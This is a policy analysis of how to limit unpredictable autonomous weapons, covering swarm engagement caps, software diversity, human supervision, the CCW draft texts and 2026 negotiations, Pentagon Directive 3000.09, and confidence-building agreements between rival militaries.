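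Returning home would also remove the main reason for making a drone autonomous if it has to fly hundreds of kilometres through jamming. A compromise is to let it continue after losing the link, but only against fixed targets that a person approved before launch. An armed patrol near a rival in peacetime has much less reason to continue after losing the link, and its permission should expire, because cancelling a patrol does little harm while a mistaken attack could start a war.

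A limit shared across a swarm can fail if the swarm splits. Suppose a swarm is allowed ten attacks in total and its drones keep a joint count. If jamming cuts communication between two halves of the swarm before the first attack, each half might count to ten separately, allowing 20 attacks. The owner can prevent this by loading ten single-use permissions onto particular drones before launch. The swarm then can't make more than ten attacks however it splits, unless someone tampers with the permissions. However, if a drone crashes, any unused permission it carries is lost.

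### Mixing software versions

All 500 drones in the example could fail together because they ran the same program. If the owner instead used five different programs on 100 drones each, a flaw in one program could cause at most 800 wrong attacks.

Dividing a swarm among different programs doesn't make flaws rarer, but it makes it less likely that every drone has one. Suppose each program has an independent 10 per cent chance of containing a dangerous flaw. With one program, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 500 drones are flawed. With five, that chance falls to one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one group is flawed rises to 41 per cent. The average number of flawed drones is 50 either way. Accidents become more frequent but smaller, which is usually better if one large accident could start a war.

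Programs trained on the same images, or written to the same mistaken specification, may share a flaw, so the real benefit is likely to be smaller. An enemy who finds a trick that works on one program would also try it on the others, and the ring that beat KataGo worked on several other Go programs. Using several programs also leaves fewer tests for each. A range that can fly 300 tests a month could give each of five programs only 60, and 60 flights without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about 5 per cent.

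The US Air Force already has the means to mix software. *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the Air Force is using a common, government-owned framework to fit its drone wingmen with programs from different companies. *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that one of these drones also takes off and lands with flight software separate from its mission software. The reported aim is a choice of suppliers, though, and neither article describes mixing programs within a formation to contain a shared flaw.

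### How much can a supervisor do?

The instructor over Arizona was an expert who was watching closely and knew exactly what the student should do, but he still couldn't save him by radio. A supervisor whose weapon picks the wrong target will often be in a worse position, because he must first notice the mistake.

A human supervisor may also be looking at false information. When Borghoff and colleagues fed their system forged sensor readings of an aircraft that didn't exist, it confirmed a threat in all ten runs. Only the supervisor's refusal prevented a mission. That supervisor was simulated, and the researchers had set it to refuse. A real supervisor would have the same forged evidence as the system.

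Automatic limits can give supervisors more time. If a drone attacks every 10 seconds and its supervisor needs a minute to recognise a fault, it can make six wrong attacks before he stops it. If it has to halt after two attacks and wait for permission, it can make only two, even if he takes ten minutes. The pause also works when jamming cuts the link, because the drone stays halted until it receives permission.

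A ship's gun facing 20 incoming missiles must not stop after two, so limiting what it may shoot at, such as small, fast objects on a course for the ship, is more useful than limiting how many targets it may engage. Engineers have to define those targets more narrowly than the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which the British Tornado also met.

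## What rules and agreements would limit unpredictable weapons?

Engineers can give a drone a time limit, a geographic boundary or a monitor that overrides its software. But the owner decides whether to use these limits, and an army that expects its rival not to use them has a reason not to either. Governments have tried to solve this by agreement. Diplomats at the UN in Geneva have spent more than ten years discussing rules, mostly about protecting civilians. Researchers have also proposed agreements between rival armed forces to stop an accident from turning into a war.

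### Predictability as a legal test

International humanitarian law, the body of rules on how armed forces may fight, forbids attacks aimed at civilians. It also forbids an attack on a military target if the attacker expects harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the military advantage he anticipates. The commander has to forecast both the harm and the advantage before the weapon strikes, and he can't compare them if he can't foresee what it will hit. The law also bans attacks whose effects can't be limited as it requires.

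The law of war has never demanded certainty about where a weapon will strike. A gunner doesn't know exactly where his next shell will land, but if he knows that 99 shells in 100 land within 150 metres of the aiming point, he can find out who lives in that area. Similarly, a drone that chooses at random among three routes could be lawful if the planner has checked all three. The legal difficulty begins when the commander can't estimate where the weapon is likely to strike.

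The American ethicist Wendell Wallach argued in April 2016 that CCW delegates should judge autonomous weapons partly by their predictability. In his testimony, *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, he called a weapon predictable if it behaves as people expected and produces the result they intended when performing the tasks it was designed for. This definition combines technical predictability with predictability of effects. Wallach accepted that predictability comes in degrees, but argued that complex systems that adapt to their surroundings will sometimes surprise their owners. Only exhaustive testing could reveal when, he said, and no armed force can afford to repeat it after every software update. A system that keeps learning in the field can't be retested at all. He concluded that even a low-risk autonomous weapon will occasionally kill civilians, start a conflict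 or escalate one.

Wallach measured risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. Suppose a robot with a machine gun and an autonomous nuclear missile each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking the wrong place. If such a mistake would kill five people with the robot and 500,000 with the missile, the expected deaths per mission are 0.0005 for the robot and 50 for the missile. A failure rate that a government might accept for the robot would be intolerable for the missile. Wallach wanted to prohibit autonomous systems that can launch nuclear warheads, and called it foolhardy to deploy any weapon that can alter its own programming.

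The formula needs a probability that testers often can't supply. Wallach's longer article, *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, instead proposes a broad ban, with exceptions only for governments that show their weapon is controllable. A weapon with an unknown failure rate would stay banned. This standard is demanding, because ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and no army requires anything similar of its soldiers. Wallach expected military strategists to compare autonomous weapons with soldiers and to find the less powerful weapons acceptable.

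The test is also hard to limit to new weapons. Wallach imagines a walking robot that carries explosives to a military outpost, which becomes a makeshift hospital before the robot arrives. A rule strict enough to ban this robot could also ban cruise missiles, which many governments already own and would not give up.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended a ban on weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently foresee. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposed restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then, but it may be full of civilians when a drone finds it in the afternoon. A tank remains a military object all day, so the commander has one less thing to predict. The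 restriction would not have protected the patients in the earlier Harpy example, because the radar in the hospital car park was military by nature. To protect them, the commander would have needed a smaller search area or a shorter flight.

The ICRC also proposed banning autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using such a weapon would not seriously risk breaking the law, because the soldier it detects may be wounded or surrendering. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, supports a similar ban. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that he also called for banning systems that people can't adequately understand, predict or control.

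### The draft of December 2025

The CCW's members asked a Group of Governmental Experts to draft, between 2024 and 2026, the elements of a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, recorded wording that delegations had provisionally agreed on, none of which would be final until they had agreed on everything. Three of its provisions dealt with unpredictability.

The most important provision would have prohibited the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. The reference to circumstances means the same weapon could be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. A Harpy searching an empty stretch of sea would probably be lawful, but the same Harpy over a city might not be. The provision also concerned a weapon's effects, not its individual actions. A swarm confined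 to a valley that holds only enemy tanks could therefore be lawful even if its owner can't say which drone will attack which tank. In the terms of Holland Michel's UNIDIR study, the provision required predictable effects but allowed a good deal of operational unpredictability.

Under another provision, states should keep effects foreseeable by limiting the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements that a weapon may carry out on its own. Much the same limits reduce damage potential, but the draft gave no figures for them, unlike the CCW's rules on scattered landmines. A government could have followed the draft with a time limit of either three hours or three weeks. Because the wording was "should", it could also have argued that it had no duty to set any limit.

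The draft would also have had states ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Suppose a swarm has orders to destroy ten missile launchers in a valley before noon. It could lose two drones and reassign the rest without changing those orders, but following a launcher over the ridge into the next valley would change them. The word "significantly" leaves room for dispute about smaller changes, such as searching for ten minutes past noon.

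This provision favours software that engineers test and then freeze. An enemy who captures a copy can learn to exploit it, but updating the software between missions would reduce that danger without breaching the provision.

The December draft did not mention escalation. It would have required each state to investigate possible violations by its own forces, but not to explain an accidental sinking to the government whose ship was lost. A limit on the number of engagements could still slow a clash between two automated forces. In the earlier model, where side A answers each attack at a rate of 0.9 and side B at 1.3, an opening attack by 10 drones led to about 1,400 launches in five minutes. If neither force could launch more than 50 drones before a person renewed its permission, the clash would stop in just over a minute, after at most 100 launches. The limit would have to exempt defences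 that shoot only at incoming weapons, because otherwise the side that reached it first could not defend itself.

### How "predictable" entered the text and left it

The December draft required armed forces to understand a weapon's capabilities and expected effects, but it did not explicitly require the weapon to be predictable. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 version did require a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. It also required the weapon's operation to be traceable, so that investigators could reconstruct what it had done, and explainable, so that they could find out why.

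The experts argued about these words in their final week of meetings, which began on 31 August. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session, gives the main positions. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had removed the word "adequate" because some delegations found it ambiguous, and had extended the requirement to the weapon's effects. Russia's delegate said it was still unclear what the terms meant or how to apply them, and offered to work on definitions. Pakistan's delegate replied that each term had a separate purpose. A commander can judge whether an attack will be lawful only if he can anticipate the weapon's behaviour, and his judgement holds only if the weapon consistently behaves that way. After an accident, nobody can hold a person responsible without a record of what happened and an explanation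 of it. In another United Nations transcript, an Australian delegate said it was difficult to use words that have separate technical meanings.

Russia had a point, because a requirement of "predictability" could mean several things if the word was left undefined. But that was a reason to define it, and Holland Michel had published usable definitions six years earlier.

The United States objected to the ban on weapons whose effects commanders can't anticipate and limit. Its delegate called the wording unclear and said it duplicated another paragraph. He was willing to work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, but did not want a new prohibition on something already prohibited. Lawyers often worry that a court or a rival government may assume a differently worded rule has a different meaning. Supporters of the ban could answer that if the law already forbids such weapons, repeating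 the prohibition would add little burden for a law-abiding government.

On 3 September the chair circulated a shorter draft. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he had removed a paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring weapons that can't comply with the law. His reasons were that some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. The chair kept the terms related to predictability and added an explanation of what they required.

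The experts adopted their report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Negotiators also cut the references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons, and narrowed the scope from international law in general to humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support.

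What happened to the rule on mission parameters is less clear. On the last afternoon, according to the United Nations, Turkey's delegate still referred to a paragraph that he thought allowed autonomous functions within parameters a person had authorised. A week later, France's delegate said the report lacked, among other things, limits on systems that change their own mission parameters. The negotiators may have dropped the rule that night, or kept so little of it that France considered it gone.

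The adopted report includes a definition, which the American delegation counted among the main achievements. The chair explained that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. Officers who send drones to attack a particular enemy formation have chosen the targets themselves, but if they tell the drones to attack any tank in an area, the drones are choosing. On this reading, a Harpy is an autonomous weapon, and a HARM that a pilot fires at a particular radar probably isn't. That would largely settle Scharre's dispute with Lundgren and Wood about older missiles, at least for diplomats. When presenting the report, the chair also mentioned a requirement that people can understand how such a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. This is close to requiring predictability, but much vaguer than the sentence it replaced.

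### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties met from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. When they finished early on Saturday 21 November, they had agreed to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028 but had not committed to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The experts will meet again in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework only after the experts have finished drafting, Jurist reported.

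Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting treaty negotiations. They and their supporters argued that existing law was not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate warned that without common rules each country would develop its own interpretation of the law. He added that another round of talks without the power to negotiate would not resolve the remaining disagreements. Panama's delegate doubted that repeating ten years of discussion was worth the cost, and proposed cutting the meetings to at most five days if governments only renewed the old mandate. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in November that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

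The United States preferred voluntary guidelines, and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it proposed five more years of talks about them. It argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons, so diplomats should explain in detail how its rules apply. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that a senior diplomat told Reuters the American position had hardened over six months. The United States had earlier objected to new concepts, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records its argument that humanitarian law does not require "human control" and that governments disagree about what the term means. In September the American delegation also suggested that governments voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law to their own weapons. This could help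 prevent escalation, which the draft rules neglect, because a navy that knows when a rival's drones may fire is less likely to provoke them by mistake.

Russia's delegate said in September that he saw no convincing arguments for any new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide for itself how people control them. At the conference, Russia objected to the agenda, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations continued informally.

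Both governments are right that the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever technology the attacker uses. But each government applies that law to its own weapons, largely in secret, and has every reason to be lenient. Existing law also sets no limit on how long a drone may search or how wide an area it may cover. A treaty would improve on existing law mainly by adding such specifics, but the negotiators had been removing specifics for months. If the 2028 instrument only repeats general principles, making it binding will do little to make weapons more predictable.

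Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules, along with Russia and the United States, Stanciuc reports. France wanted a document with both binding and voluntary parts. Some of the treaty's supporters softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

Campaigners note that in September 76 states backed moving to negotiations on a treaty, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority. During the November conference the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. It also says that 130 favour one in some form and only about a dozen are opposed. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision that the majority supports.

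Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. When the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, a group of governments negotiated a separate treaty in Ottawa, and according to Wallach's article, 162 countries had committed themselves to it. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might still protect civilians by making such weapons disreputable. It would do little about a clash between two swarms in the Taiwan Strait, because the countries most likely to fight there would not join.

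### The Pentagon's own rules

American policy on these weapons is set out in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Sari (2026) still cites the version of 25 January 2023, although Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in May 2026 that the directive needed updating.

The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", and a commander can exercise that judgment when launching the weapon, without approving each target. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development begins and again before the weapons enter service. The main exceptions are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, and weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against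 equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

Parts of the directive are stricter than anything left in the Geneva text. Tests must show that a weapon works as its users expect in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further instructions. The United States already asks its own engineers for a kind of predictability, which suggests that it objected in Geneva less to the idea than to making it an international obligation.

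The Pentagon must tell Congress when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons, but it doesn't need any other government's consent. Chinese officers can't check whether a particular drone went through the review the directive requires. They also can't tell how thorough the tests were, and the office that oversees operational testing now has about half its former staff. The directive's stated purpose is to reduce unintended engagements, so it may prevent the first mistaken shot, but it contains no procedure for American and Chinese forces to follow together after one.

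### Agreements between rivals

Inspectors can't reliably check a promise about software, because its owner can change the software as soon as they leave. Several proposals avoid this problem by regulating what machines visibly do:

| Measure | What both sides would promise | What each could check |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents agreement | Keep armed drones at a set distance and stage no mock attacks | Distances and manoeuvres, by radar and camera |
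| Keep-out zones | Send no autonomous weapons into certain areas | Whether a drone enters, but not who or what is choosing its targets |
| Markings | Show by a light or radio signal that a drone is operating autonomously | Whether the signal is on, but not whether it is true |
| Hotline | Answer calls and explain accidents | Whether anyone answers, but not whether the explanation is true |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Leave the decision to use them to people | Almost nothing |

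The incidents agreement has the best precedent. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other, and some collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. It did not limit how many ships either side could have or what weapons they carried. Officers from both navies met every year to review the incidents that still occurred. Neither side needed to inspect the other's ships, because each crew could see what the other did.

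Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. The most useful rule in it would probably be a minimum distance, because distance gives people time:

minimum distance = closing speed × time people need to respond

If two drones fly towards each other at 50 metres per second each, and an officer needs 60 seconds to assess the situation and intervene, the drones should stay at least 100 × 60 = 6,000 metres apart. If they carry missiles that fly at 1,000 metres per second, giving the officer the same 60 seconds requires 60 kilometres. The Strait of Hormuz is only about 40 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so two forces armed with such missiles could not both patrol it and keep that distance. An agreement could still allow drones with shorter-range weapons there.

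Programming a drone to obey such a rule is harder than ordering a captain to. A captain can recognise a mock attack, but a drone needs a definition in terms of speed, angle and distance. Once both sides know the numbers, they can exploit them. If the drones always turn away at six kilometres, a patrol boat can herd them out of a disputed area without firing. The United States and China have had rules of behaviour for encounters between their ships and aircraft since 2014, but the two governments wrote them with crews in mind.

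An agreement on incidents is meant to limit escalation, and it benefits civilians mainly if it prevents a war. Keep-out zones can help limit escalation and also protect civilians directly, since a zone without armed drones is safer for navies and fishing crews. A radar operator who sees a drone enter the zone can't tell whether a distant pilot is choosing its targets, so a ban on autonomous drones alone would lead to repeated disputes. A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, but both sides would have to give up remotely piloted patrols that they may consider harmless. They would also have to agree on a boundary in waters that both may claim.

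Marking autonomous weapons could help others interpret their behavior. An officer who knows that software is flying a drone won't take its sudden turn as a signal from the enemy commander. But he has to trust the owner's marking. A government might falsely mark its drones as autonomous to frighten others into keeping their distance, or hide their autonomy so that its threats seem deliberate. Markings therefore seem the weakest of the measures that deal with conventional weapons.

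A hotline is too slow to stop a clash that lasts five minutes. If the other side answers, it could help in the following hours, when governments decide whether to retaliate. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Even if somebody answers, the explanation may not persuade him. In the earlier example, claiming a malfunction lowered the victims' estimate of the probability that the attack was deliberate only from 50 to 44 per cent, while grounding the drones lowered it to 9 per cent. An agreement could require both sides to ground their armed drones in the area for perhaps 48 hours after any clash. A government that had not meant to attack would then have less reason to fear being attacked while its own drones were grounded, and both sides could check by radar that the other had complied.

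Making this compulsory would weaken it as a sign of innocence, because a guilty government might comply to avoid giving itself away. If it did so half the time, while an innocent government always did, the victims' estimate would be:

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.33

That is less reassuring than 9 per cent. But when both sides comply, no drones are in the air to start a second clash, whatever caused the first.

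Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on 16 November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only the last and most dangerous step of escalation. It has no definitions or means of verification, and neither government could see into the other's command posts to check compliance. It probably required little change from either government, since leaders already have strong reasons to keep that decision themselves. It also leaves open how far they may rely on software for advice.

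The statement also does not cover the more plausible route to a nuclear crisis, in which a conventional drone destroys a radar that also watches for nuclear missiles. Keep-out zones around such radars would address that danger, and satellites could help monitor the zones. But each government would first have to tell its rival which radars serve its nuclear forces, and a rival planning a first strike would want that list.
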